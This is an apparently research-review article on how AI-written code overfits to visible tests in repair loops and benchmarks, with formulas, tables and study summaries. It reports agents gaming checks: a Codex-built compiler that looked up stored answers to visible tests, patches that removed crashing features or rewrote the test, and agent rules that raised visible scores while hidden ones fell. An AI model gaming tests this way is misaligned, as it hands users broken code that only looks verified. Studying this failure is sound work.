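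A harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent had solved only 45.9% of the full set, SWE-ABS lowered scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points. This drop is not quite comparable with the one on Verified, because the 150 tasks came only from those that at least one agent had solved. Leaving out unsolved tasks, where scores can't fall, makes the average drop larger.

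The top Verified score has since reached 95.0%, according to *Vibe Coding*. Subtracting 15 points from that score would be wrong, because newer agents may make fewer of these mistakes. Scores can also be too high for reasons unrelated to tests. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) renamed and rearranged the projects' code without changing what it did, and four models scored 6.0 to 14.4 points lower. The researchers conclude that the models had partly memorised the originals.

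### Why contest suites let less through

Programming contest sites accept a submitted program only if it passes all of their hidden tests. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked 20,375 accepted submissions, all written by people, to 106 problems on the Japanese contest site AtCoder.

For each problem, five coding agents received the statement and one accepted solution, and each wrote up to 50 test inputs. They saw neither the official tests nor the submissions they were auditing. The tests by OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, exposed 589 wrong submissions, or 2.9% of the sample. The five agents' tests together exposed 906, or 4.4%.

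A separate experiment in the same paper used 26,682 submissions already known to be wrong. The official tests caught 93.6% of them, the agents' tests caught 91.9% to 93.2%, and random inputs caught 82.7%. The official figure is below 100% mainly because the scoring ignored programs that failed only by running out of time. The 1.7-point gap between the official tests and the weakest agent's tests is not the share of wrong programs that the official tests missed. The agents' tests are almost as good as the official tests at catching ordinary mistakes, which makes them a credible second check and perhaps a remedy where good tests are lacking.

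Xie and colleagues took more care than most to avoid marking correct programs as wrong. They used eight accepted solutions to determine the right output for each input, and a separate program, written from the problem statement alone, to check that the input was allowed. Across the five agents, the input check cleared 1,094 submissions that had failed only on inputs the problem forbids, more than the 906 that remained. For Codex, a vote among more accepted programs cleared another 125, nearly all on one problem. One of the researchers then reviewed a sample of 203 findings by hand and overturned none.

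Several advantages of contest tests explain the smaller gap. Contest organizers write tests to reject strangers' wrong programs, whereas a developer who fixes a bug usually writes a test or two to confirm the fix. Contest problems also have many more tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) prints part of the hidden suite for a problem on Codeforces, another contest site. That suite has over a hundred tests that are longer and harder than the public examples. Issues in software projects are also rarely as precise as contest problems, which state exactly which inputs are allowed and, in this sample, had only one right answer for each input.

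The number of tests matters even when the problems are of the same kind. Xie and colleagues also collected 596 programs that language models had written for recent Codeforces problems and that passed the few public examples. At least 63 of them (10.6%) turned out to be wrong when tested further. This isn't a clean comparison with AtCoder, because the programmers and the problems were different, but it is consistent with fewer tests letting more wrong programs pass.

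Of the results here, the AtCoder one also comes closest to testing repair. Contestants can usually resubmit after a rejection, so some of the accepted programs had probably been revised several times against the official suite, with only its verdict as feedback. Still, only a small share of the accepted programs were wrong.

That share is a minimum, since the agents wrote their tests without seeing the submissions. An auditor that reads the code first can target its weak points. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes how one such system, Arbiter, attacked a program that had received full marks from USACO, an American programming olympiad. The problem involves up to 200,000 cows, each with a strategy for a game. The program had a loop whose running time grew with the square of the number of cows that shared a strategy. Arbiter gave every cow the same strategy, and the program exceeded the time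 limit.

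## Why does repeating until the tests pass let wrong code through?

Each retry gives a wrong program another chance to pass the visible tests, and the loop stops at the first program that passes. Hard tasks get the most retries, and a passing program is also most likely to be wrong on those tasks. A test suite that accepts few wrong programs on a single attempt can therefore accept many in a loop. This happens even with blind resampling, where the model starts again without ever seeing a test result.

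### Many attempts at one task

Suppose each attempt at a task has probability c of producing a correct program that passes the visible tests, and probability f of producing a false positive, a wrong program that also passes them. Otherwise, with probability 1 − c − f, the program fails a visible test and the loop repeats.

For attempt number k to deliver a correct program, the k − 1 attempts before it must all have failed visibly. The chance of this is (1 − c − f)^(k−1) × c. Adding these chances together for every attempt up to a limit of K gives:

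chance of a correct accepted program = c/(c + f) × (1 − (1 − c − f)^K)

The chance of a wrong accepted program is the same expression with f on top of the fraction instead of c.

The part in the large brackets is the chance that at least one program passes within K attempts, and it approaches 1 as K grows. The fraction c/(c + f) is the share of passing programs that are correct, and more attempts can't raise it because it does not depend on K.

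On a hard task with c = 0.02 and f = 0.06, one attempt has a 2% chance of delivering a correct program and a 6% chance of delivering a wrong one. With up to twenty attempts, these chances rise to 20% and 61%. The loop is ten times as likely to succeed as a single attempt, but a program that passes is still wrong three times out of four. If the tests caught every wrong program, up to twenty attempts would deliver a correct program 33% of the time.

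*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a procedure that draws all its samples first and then submits a random one that passed. This is equivalent to putting the samples in random order and stopping at the first pass. The paper also shows that the loss compared with perfect tests is at most K × f, so weak tests do little harm over the first few attempts if f is small.

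The formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, which is false when a model keeps writing nearly the same program. Tests that wrongly reject correct programs lower c, and therefore the share of passing programs that are correct.

### Easy tasks leave the loop first

The share of correct programs stays constant on a single task but falls across a mixture of tasks. In an invented example of 100 tasks, 50 are easy, with c = 0.60 and f = 0.02, and 50 are hard, with c = 0.02 and f = 0.06 as before.

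| Attempts allowed | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Overfitting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 52 | 14 | 22% |
| 20 | 59 | 32 | 35% |
| No limit | 61 | 39 | 39% |

The model and the tests are the same in every row. By the fifth attempt nearly all the easy tasks have left the loop, so the later attempts go to hard tasks, where three out of four passing programs are wrong.

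How many attempts to allow depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does no harm, more attempts are always worthwhile, since the number of correct programs keeps rising. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit in this example is four attempts, and allowing twenty is slightly worse than allowing one.

The same thing can happen when developers collect a model's own solutions to train it further. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of training for mathematical reasoning, gives a formula for the chance that an accepted solution is wrong that also does not include the number of samples. But with enough samples, even problems that the model almost never solves begin to yield accepted solutions. These are the most likely to be wrong, and they end up in the training data.

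A loop that runs until the tests pass gives most of its attempts to the hardest tasks, even if nobody intended it to. Some methods do this on purpose. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) surveyed 221 papers on dividing computing effort between problems and found at least 13 that give the hardest problems the most attempts. This can be wasteful even with perfect tests. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, adding one more to a plan of k attempts raises the chance of success by p × (1 − p)^k. The gain from a tenth attempt is largest on problems the model solves one time in ten, and close to zero on problems it almost never solves.

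Better allocation, based on records of how a related model had done on the same problems, raised the share solved in Bae's hardest set from 14% to 27%. But the gain almost disappeared when the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers. This is probably because, according to the formula, such a checker accepts almost as many wrong answers as right ones on a problem that the model solves 5% of the time.

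### The ceiling on resampling

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested repeated sampling with as many as 10,000 samples per problem and found that the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept growing with the number drawn. It also cautioned that unit tests are less thorough than proof checkers and can accept wrong programs.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, gave the first full demonstration of how those false positives affect language models that make repeated attempts. They tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by resampling until the tests passed, using the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the visible suites and the much larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites as the hidden ones.

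They used at least 200 samples per HumanEval+ task and 50 per MBPP+ task from each model. The models ranged from small ones such as Vicuna 7B and CodeGen to GPT-4o. They excluded tasks where the larger suite seemed faulty, for instance where programs that failed the original tests passed the larger suite. That left 150 tasks from HumanEval+ and 321 from MBPP+.

Models whose single attempts were correct less often had higher overfitting rates, meaning that a larger share of their passing programs were wrong. The relationship was nearly linear and held across models from different companies. In one example, CodeGen-6B wrote a program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted each number to a whole number. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

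This limits what a weak model can achieve by retrying. If a strong model's single attempt is right more often than the weak model's passing programs are, no number of retries will let the weak model catch up. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models' passing programs were right less often than one attempt by GPT-4o. Some weaker models' passing programs were right more often, so the limit does not apply to every weaker model.

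The pattern came mostly from tasks with poor tests. The difference between weak and strong models was larger on the 70 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 MBPP+ tasks where fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. The exact ceilings are uncertain for the weakest models. Cohere's Command Light, for example, produced no passing program on many HumanEval+ tasks after 1,000 samples each, so we don't know what share of its passing programs would be correct on those tasks.

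### How many attempts are worth making

Stroebl and colleagues then penalized false positives. For each model, they took 200 samples per HumanEval task, shuffled them 1,000 times, and stopped at the first sample that passed or after K attempts. A correct program earned 1 point, and a task with no passing program earned nothing. The penalty for a wrong program that passed was 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points.

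With a penalty of 4 for accepting a wrong program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. At high enough penalties, the best limit was zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all. These results treat computing as free, so the limit comes entirely from the wrong programs.

The explanation is the one in the invented example. HumanEval tasks fall into two groups for most models, those they nearly always solve and those they rarely solve. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple version of this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B:

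- 58% of tasks are easy, and the model solves them 87% of the time.
- The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time.
- The visible tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

With these values, the overfitting rate is 16% after one attempt and approaches 28% with unlimited attempts. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the model should try only once.

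The measured curves varied more than this. The overfitting rate rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, so many more attempts were worthwhile for those models when a wrong program did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no obvious reason for the difference. People wrote all of the visible tests in their study, and a suite written by a language model might reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

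### Do stronger models fool the tests less?

Iyengar reanalysed Stroebl and colleagues' samples and reported that the "false positive rate" on HumanEval rose with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This sounds like the opposite of what Stroebl and colleagues found, but Iyengar describes the analysis as a replication.

Both results can be true because the two papers measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is the overfitting rate. Iyengar uses it for the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a weak model gets 10 of 100 programs right, and 2% of its 90 wrong programs pass the tests. On average, 1.8 of its 11.8 passing programs are wrong, or 15%. If a strong model gets 90 right and 30% of its 10 wrong programs pass, then 3 of its 93 passing programs are wrong, or 3%. The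 strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests catch a smaller share of them, probably because its wrong programs are closer to being right.

This matters when a strong model attempts tasks it rarely solves. If only one in ten of its programs is correct and the tests still accept 30% of the wrong ones, 73% of the programs that pass will be wrong. So a low overfitting rate on ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee that a strong model can safely retry difficult ones.

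How well the tests catch wrong code also varies a lot from task to task. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written for CodeContests, a collection of programming contest problems, first on the public example tests and then on all the tests. For most problems, no wrong programs passed the public tests, but for some, a large share did. A repair loop can therefore be safe on most of a benchmark but let through a lot of wrong code on a few problems, and an average over the benchmark would hide this.

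### Results with newer models

Most of the models in those two studies are now old, but *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) used a newer one, Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. The study used contest problems published after the model's training data ended, and kept only those the model solved sometimes but less than 70% of the time. It checked the model's programs with tests of varying strength, including some artificial checkers built to reject a fixed share of wrong programs. Drawing more samples helped mainly when the checker was strong enough to reject wrong programs, as the formula predicts.

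Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested much more capable models on a different kind of task, fixing security flaws in C and C++ programs. They gave coding agents 213 flaws, each with one input that crashed the program as the visible test. For hidden tests, they generated more inputs that trigger the same flaw, and harmless inputs on which the patched program should behave exactly like a reference solution. They also ran the project's own unit tests.

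Six of the models ran in the same agent software, OpenHands, so they are fairly easy to compare. The overfitting rates here come from the two pass rates that Shen and colleagues report.

| Model | Stopped the given crash | Also passed the hidden tests | Overfitting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 47.9% | 48% |
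| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 38.0% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 31.5% | 45% |

In each pair of models from the same company, the one that solved more tasks also overfitted less, which agrees with Stroebl and colleagues. GPT-5 stopped almost as many crashes as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its solve rate was 16 points lower. The pattern is weaker between companies. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved fewer tasks than Claude Opus 4.8, but a smaller share of its passing patches were wrong.

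These rates are high partly because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. A patch at the point of the crash is more likely to be wrong for these flaws than for an ordinary bug.

Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task only increased the share of tasks solved by OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, from 59.2% to 61.5%. The agent had reached the $5 limit on just 6.6% of tasks. On most tasks, it had already accepted a patch as finished and stopped, so a larger budget could not help it correct the patch.

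Zhao and colleagues found that weaker models also failed more of the hidden tests on SpecBench, where agents build whole programs, even though all the models passed nearly all the visible tests. More rounds of work did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test results, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

### What feedback adds

The formula so far covers only selection, where the model draws every program from the same distribution and we use the tests to pick one. A repair loop also shows the model each failure, which changes the distribution the next program comes from, so c and f change from round to round.

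The share of accepted programs that are correct is then an average of c/(c + f) over the rounds, weighted by how likely the loop is to accept a program in each round. The ceiling is no longer fixed, because feedback can raise or lower the ratio of c to f, and the ceiling rises or falls with it.

On the hard task from before, a quarter of passing programs are correct. Suppose, again with invented values, that feedback raises c from 0.02 to 0.20 and f from 0.06 to 0.10. Two thirds of the programs that pass in that round will then be correct. If feedback instead raises c to 0.04 and f to 0.40, only 9% will be correct, even though c has doubled. The chance of passing the visible tests rises to 30% in the first case and 44% in the second, so a developer who watched only that number would choose the worse loop.

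Whether repeated repair produces correct code depends largely on whether the easiest edit that makes the failing test pass is also the right one. Sometimes it is. For example, ChatGPT wrote a HumanEval function that returned the common elements of two lists out of order. A failing test would show that the order was wrong, and the obvious repair, sorting at the end, works for every input.

In other cases, the easiest edit handles only the input that failed. One flaw Shen and colleagues describe is in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler should pack a function's arguments into an array once there are 15, but for one kind of assignment it failed to do so in time. Another part of the program then treated an ordinary value as the array and crashed.

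The developers fixed the compiler. An agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but similar assignments could still cause one. If the first argument was an array, the program would pass the check and continue with the wrong arguments.

Patches like this were common. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the given crash but failed the hidden tests, 41 were local checks that missed other inputs triggering the same flaw. Some patches by other agents removed the feature that crashed, much as GenProg's had done a decade earlier. One deleted the block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections. The study doesn't show how much of this came from feedback, since every agent had the crashing input from the start and could have written a narrow patch on its first attempt.

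Steering and selection can reinforce each other. Zhao and colleagues describe a search in which Codex had to write a C compiler and could run the visible tests as it worked. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version looked up stored answers to the visible tests, and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. Access to the tests made the later version possible, and the search kept it because it had the higher visible score.

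More informative feedback did not have a consistent effect either. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap for a database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the compiler task grew by 25 points. They suggest that richer tests help an agent that can build the right solution but hasn't needed to, and can widen the gap when the solution is too difficult for the agent.

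The formula doesn't show whether feedback raises c more than f for a particular model and kind of task. A repair loop's overfitting rate doesn't show this on its own either, because selection would let some wrong programs through even without feedback. Separating the effects of feedback and selection requires running repair and blind resampling on the same tasks, with the same visible tests and the same number of attempts.

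## How often does code repaired against visible tests fail hidden ones?

Published overfitting rates range from about 5% on short Python functions to 40% on contest problems, and are 26% to 36% for bug fixes in large projects. These rates include every program that eventually passed the visible tests, even the many that passed at the first attempt and needed no repair. Programs that passed only after repair failed the hidden tests more often, at rates of 25% and about 60% in two studies that allow the calculation.

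Most of those programs were probably wrong before the repair too. The loop rarely broke correct code. More often, it made incorrect code pass the visible tests without correcting it.

### Bugs in large projects

Ahmed and colleagues ran their study on 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified, once with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and once with GPT-4o. Agentless generated the first patches. e-Otter++ generated the visible tests, and the hidden tests were the developers' own. Only patches that failed their visible test entered the 15-round repair loop.

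| Model | Patches | Passed the generated test | Also passed the hidden tests | Failed the hidden tests | Overfitting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First patches | 229 | 179 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Added by the loop | 22 | 8 | 14 | 63.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Total after the loop | 251 | 187 | 64 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | First patches | 176 | 118 | 58 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | Added by the loop | 22 | 9 | 13 | 59.1% |
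| GPT-4o | Total after the loop | 198 | 127 | 71 | 35.9% |

Most of the overfitting was there before the loop began, since 50 of Claude's 64 overfitted patches were first patches. But tests had already helped choose those patches. Agentless can write up to 40 candidates for an issue and uses a test it generates to help pick one, so 21.8% isn't the rate for code that no test has influenced.

The loop also produced a net gain of only 5 correctly fixed issues out of the 220 it worked on with Claude. It got 22 patches to pass, of which 8 were correct by the hidden tests. One of those 8 had already passed the hidden tests before the loop started, and in two other issues the first patch had been correct but the loop's version was not.

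Those two issues are the only ones where the loop replaced a correct patch with a wrong one, so at least 12 of the 14 overfitted patches that the loop added were already wrong when it received them. For those already-wrong patches, a developer would have seen a failing test before the loop and a passing one afterwards.

### Hiding the test, or revealing the hidden ones

If the model overfits because it can see the test, hiding the test should help. Ahmed and colleagues tried this in two steps. They first removed the test but kept the hints the repair loop gathers, such as the line suspected of causing the bug and the most relevant line of the bug report. Then they removed the hints too and told the model only that its patch had not yet passed the test.

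| What the model received | Claude: new passes | Of these, wrong | GPT-4o: new passes | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test and the hints | 22 | 14 (64%) | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| The hints only | 18 | 13 (72%) | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| Neither | 14 | 8 (57%) | 16 | 11 (69%) |

When the model was given less information, fewer patches passed, but about the same share of those were wrong. Across both models, removing the test and the hints cut the wrong patches from 27 to 19 and the correct ones from 17 to 11. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the overfitting comes from stopping at the first patch that passes, since the loop does that whether or not the model is shown the test. The counts are too small to rank the three versions.

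In the opposite experiment, Ahmed and colleagues let the loop repair code against the developers' own tests. Most new bugs have no such tests yet, but the experiment shows how much the loop could gain from better tests. With Claude, 13 of the 223 patches (5.8%) that passed the developers' tests broke older behaviour that the regression tests check. With GPT-4o, 22 of 194 (11.3%) did.

These rates are much lower than those with generated tests, but they measure something narrower, because a patch that passed the developers' tests could overfit only by breaking something else. They also don't measure the harm done by repair. Only 25 of Claude's 223 patches needed the repair loop to pass. The rest passed on the first attempt, so some or all of the 13 that overfit may never have gone through the loop.

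Even with these tests to work from, the loop resolved few extra issues. Ahmed and colleagues report that Claude resolved 14 more of the 449 issues (about 3%), going from 229 to 243. Their table for this experiment counts only 210 resolved, so the totals are uncertain. About half of the issues never passed the developers' tests in 15 rounds. Better tests would not have helped with those issues, because the model was unable to write the fix. Both models are well behind current ones, which would probably resolve more issues.

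### Did the repair cause the overfitting?

The 63.6% and 21.8% rates come from different issues, so they don't show that repair triples the risk of failing hidden tests. The lower rate is for the 229 issues where Claude's first patch passed the visible tests. The higher rate is for 22 patches that passed only after repair, from the 220 issues where the first patch failed. Those 220 issues are probably harder, and a passing patch is more likely to be wrong on a hard issue, whether or not it was repaired.

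The rise in the overall rate, from 21.8% to 25.5%, has the same weakness. The loop did not change the 229 first patches, so the rate would rise unless at least 18 of the 22 new patches were correct, which few methods would achieve on issues the model had just failed.

Some of the generated tests were also wrong, or at least stricter than the developers' tests. Of the 223 Claude patches that passed the developers' tests, 25 passed only after repair, so the other 198 must have passed without it. Only 179 first patches passed both the developers' tests and the generated one. The generated test therefore seems to have rejected about 19 correct patches, or 50 if the paper's total of 229 resolved issues is right. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 48. The code for those issues needed no repair, so the loop could only rewrite the test or make the code worse.

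The loop sometimes rewrote the test. Of Claude's 22 new passes, 3 came from changing only the test, so their code was still the first patch and isn't quite "repaired code". One more came from changing both the test and the code. For GPT-4o, 2 new passes came from changing only the test and 4 from changing both.

The numbers are small, too. If 14 of 22 patches are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

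The missing control is blind resampling on the same 220 issues. Claude would write up to 15 fresh patches for each issue without seeing the test failure, stopping at the first one to pass the same generated test. The feedback would be to blame if far fewer than 64% of these passing patches failed the hidden tests, but not if about 64% did. A quicker check would be to run each generated test on the developers' fix and set aside the issues where the fix fails, because satisfying a mistaken test is a different problem from satisfying an incomplete one.

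Ahmed and colleagues looked for a warning sign of overfitting in the Claude patches that passed the generated test by measuring the share of changed lines that the test ran. The average was 95% for patches that also passed the hidden tests and 90% for overfitted ones, with medians of 100% and just under 80%. A mistake is easy to miss in a line that the test never runs, and in the overfitted Django patch the visible test never reached the line that shows the placeholder. But an average of 90% with a median below 80% means that many overfitted patches had full or nearly full coverage, so a developer who rejected patches with low coverage would still accept them.

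### Repairing the same first draft

*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner before-and-after comparison. Liang and colleagues used 31 short Python tasks in which careless code leaves a security hole, and five models (four versions of Qwen with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). Not every model attempted every task, but five attempts at each pairing of model and task that was tried gave 465 first drafts. They scored each draft, then gave the same draft to a repair loop that allowed up to two revisions.

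The tests were split into visible and hidden sets by type of behaviour or attack, so the hidden tests did more than repeat the visible ones with new numbers. One program that checked web addresses passed all the visible tests but failed hidden ones with deeply nested subdomains and encoded separators.

| | Passed the visible tests | Failed the hidden tests | Overfitting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 213 | 12 | 5.6% |
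| Added by the loop | 147 | 37 | 25% |
| Total after the loop | 360 | 49 | 13.6% |

As in Ahmed and colleagues' study, programs that passed the visible tests only after repair overfitted several times as often as those that passed at once, and the same caution about harder tasks applies. But the repair loop helped much more here, turning 83 programs that had failed the hidden tests into ones that passed, and only 3 that had passed into ones that failed. So at least 34 of the 37 overfitted programs it added had already failed the hidden tests before repair.

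Better visible tests probably explain part of this. Liang and colleagues accepted most of their tests only after a secure program passed them and a deliberately vulnerable one failed, and three doctoral students then reviewed the tests. Ahmed and colleagues' loop relied on a single test that a model wrote from a bug report. Liang and colleagues' tasks were also far smaller.

How the loop presented failures made almost no difference. A version that sent at most two failures per round, with security problems first, made 80 repairs and broke no program that had passed all the hidden tests. It did break the intended function of 8 working but insecure drafts, and its overfitting rate was 13.9%.

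A rising overfitting rate can be misleading, because repair may also increase the number of working programs. On one of the three benchmarks, 7 of DeepSeek's 55 drafts failed a visible test, and the other 48 passed every test, visible and hidden. After repair, all 55 passed the visible tests, but 3 of the 7 still failed hidden ones. The overfitting rate rose from 0% to 5.5%, while the number of programs that passed the hidden tests rose from 49, including one that had failed a visible test, to 52. But passing the visible tests became weaker evidence that a program worked.

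Visible tests can cause overfitting even without a repair loop. When Liang and colleagues put all the visible tests in the original request, 389 of the 465 drafts passed them, and 73 of those (18.8%) failed the hidden tests, a higher rate than after repair. The share of all drafts that passed the hidden tests still rose by an average of 19 percentage points, although it fell for two of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. These drafts were new programs, so this comparison is less direct than the one for repair.

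The 465 drafts cover only 31 tasks, and no difference between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The exact rates shouldn't be assumed to hold for other tasks.

### Short functions and contest problems

*Planning-Driven Programming* (Lei, Chang and colleagues, 2024) counted the problems on which four repair methods passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. All four used GPT-3.5, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. In Self-Debugging, the model explains its own code before correcting it. LDB shows the model the variables' values as the program runs. MapCoder writes several plans and tries them in turn. LPW, the method the paper introduces, works through a plan on each visible test before writing any code. Self-Debugging, LDB and LPW could revise the code up to 12 times, and MapCoder had a similar limit.

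Lei and colleagues report these failures as a share of all problems. The overfitting rates here combine that share with each method's accuracy.

| Method | HumanEval: passed only visible tests | HumanEval: overfitting rate | MBPP: passed only visible tests | MBPP: overfitting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | 4.3% | 5% | 13.0% | 15% |
| Self-Debugging | 4.3% | 5% | 10.4% | 13% |
| LDB | 4.9% | 6% | 10.4% | 13% |
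| LPW | 4.9% | 5% | 8.8% | 10% |

The four methods barely differ on HumanEval, and Lei and colleagues note that the methods tended to overfit on the same problems. This suggests that overfitting depends more on the tests and task descriptions than on the repair method. MBPP's descriptions are shorter and vaguer than HumanEval's, and each MBPP problem in this study had only one visible test.

On HumanEval, LPW overfitted on 8 problems and MapCoder on 7. Lei and colleagues also give these cases as a share of each method's failures, which is 44% for LPW and 19% for MapCoder. LPW's share is higher because it had fewer failures of other kinds.

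All these rates also depend on the hidden tests. MBPP had just two hidden tests per problem. HumanEval-ET and MBPP-ET keep the same problems but add about 100 tests to each. Measured with these larger suites, LPW's overfitting rate is about 18% on HumanEval and 32% on MBPP, instead of 5% and 10%. The visible tests were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how thorough the hidden tests were.

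Repair also helped less under the stronger suites. LDB starts from first drafts that Lei and colleagues scored separately, and changes only those that fail a visible test, so its accuracy gain comes entirely from repair. Under the augmented suites, that gain fell from 5.0 points to 2.8 on MBPP and from 8.5 to 6.1 on HumanEval. In relative terms, these gains shrank at least about twice as much as first-draft accuracy. Self-Debugging's gains held up better, falling from 3.8 points to 3.2 on MBPP and from 6.7 to 5.5 on HumanEval. A gain of 5 points on MBPP is only 25 problems, so these results only hint that repaired programs are more fragile than first drafts.

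Lei and colleagues tested LDB and LPW with GPT-4o on harder problems. On recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding newly published contest problems, the overfitting rates were 16% for LDB and 18% for LPW. They were 17% and 12% on APPS, an older collection, and 40% and 36% on CodeContests. APPS and CodeContests both had about two visible tests per problem, but APPS had an average of 5 hidden tests and CodeContests had 23, so some of the difference between their overfitting rates is probably due to the number of hidden tests.

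A small gap in the visible tests can let a wrong program pass. One of the few HumanEval problems that GPT-4o still got wrong was to count the sentences that start with the word "I". Its program counted sentences that start with the letter "I", and no visible test distinguished the two. When Lei and colleagues moved one failed hidden test into the visible set, the model wrote a correct program. Extra tests didn't help on another problem, about nested brackets.

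The strength of the visible suite matters in the same way even without repair. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) drew 24 independent programs per problem from each of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Their counts imply that 15% to 16% of the programs that passed MBPP's three visible tests failed the augmented suite. On LiveCodeBench, where they made half of each problem's test cases visible, the rate was about 5%.

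### Repairing with public tests and without them

In *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, Silva and Perera (2026) compared CodeSIM, which repairs code against visible tests, with their own method, DryRUN, which never uses them. CodeSIM runs each program on the public tests that come with a contest problem and accepts it if they pass. If one fails, the model traces the program by hand on that test and tries to correct it. In DryRUN, the model never sees an example or runs the code. It revises its plan twice, invents its own inputs, traces the program on them in two rounds of revision, and then polishes the result.

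They used 80 LiveCodeBench problems from after March 2025, including 37 hard ones, and averaged three runs.

| Model | Method | All 80 problems correct | 37 hard problems correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | CodeSIM | 64.2% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | DryRUN | 67.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | CodeSIM | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | DryRUN | 69.6% | 49.6% |

Silva and Perera define the "overconfidence gap" as the share of problems on which a program passes the public tests but fails the hidden ones. On the hard problems, CodeSIM had a larger gap than DryRUN with both models, and they suggest that this overconfidence may explain the differences in performance. With GPT-5 mini, CodeSIM was also less accurate than DryRUN on those problems, which fits that explanation. But with Gemini 3 Flash, CodeSIM was more accurate despite its larger gap.

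The stopping rule explains how both can happen. Every correct program should pass the public tests, so the share of problems whose programs pass them is the accuracy plus the gap. A loop that continues until the public tests pass pushes that total towards 100%. Any problem it can't solve then adds to the gap, unless the loop runs out of attempts before the public tests pass. DryRUN doesn't check the public tests, so some of its wrong programs fail them and don't add to the gap.

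Suppose a method that doesn't use tests attempts 100 hard problems. It gets 50 right, 15 pass only the public tests, and 35 fail the public tests. A repair loop takes those 35 and corrects 8, gets another 15 to pass only the public tests, and leaves 12 still failing them. Accuracy rises from 50% to 58%, but the gap between the public and hidden pass rates doubles from 15 to 30 points. The gap grows without the loop breaking any correct programs, because the 15 it adds were already wrong.

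A smaller gap is therefore not an advantage in itself. DryRUN's wrong programs that would fail a public test are no better than CodeSIM's wrong programs that pass the public tests. Because DryRUN runs no tests, its user gets no warning that a program is wrong, whether or not it would fail a public test.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the public tests, because the two methods differ in several other ways. On the hard problems with GPT-5 mini, writing a plan first raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, and revising the plan twice raised it to 49%. The two rounds of tracing on invented inputs added only about 1 point, and the final polish brought it to 53%. Most of DryRUN's gain came from planning, which a method that uses public tests could also do. CodeSIM's result on these problems also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points, and a lead of 12 points is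 only four or five problems out of 37.

The tests may matter more for weaker models. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, CodeSIM solved 13 of the 18 easy problems and DryRUN solved 6.

### What happens from round to round

Most studies score only the finished program, so they can't show when the overfitting appeared, but Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between visible and hidden results on SpecBench after every step. Of the three coding agents they tested, OpenCode had the widest typical gap for most of the run. Codex and Claude Code began with smaller gaps, which grew in the later steps. The typical gap stayed flatter under a search that always kept the version with the best visible score so far.

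The gap can grow without the program getting worse if the visible score rises faster than the hidden one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that later steps often add a fix for a single feature without improving the code that features share, which would raise the visible score and leave the hidden one about the same.

In some cases the hidden score falls. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, with some example tasks visible and others hidden. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried to improve an agent by adding rules that look for keywords in a task and apply a ready-made procedure for that category of task. The categories came from the visible tasks. Scores on those tasks rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points, but scores on the hidden tasks fell by about 15 points in both cases.

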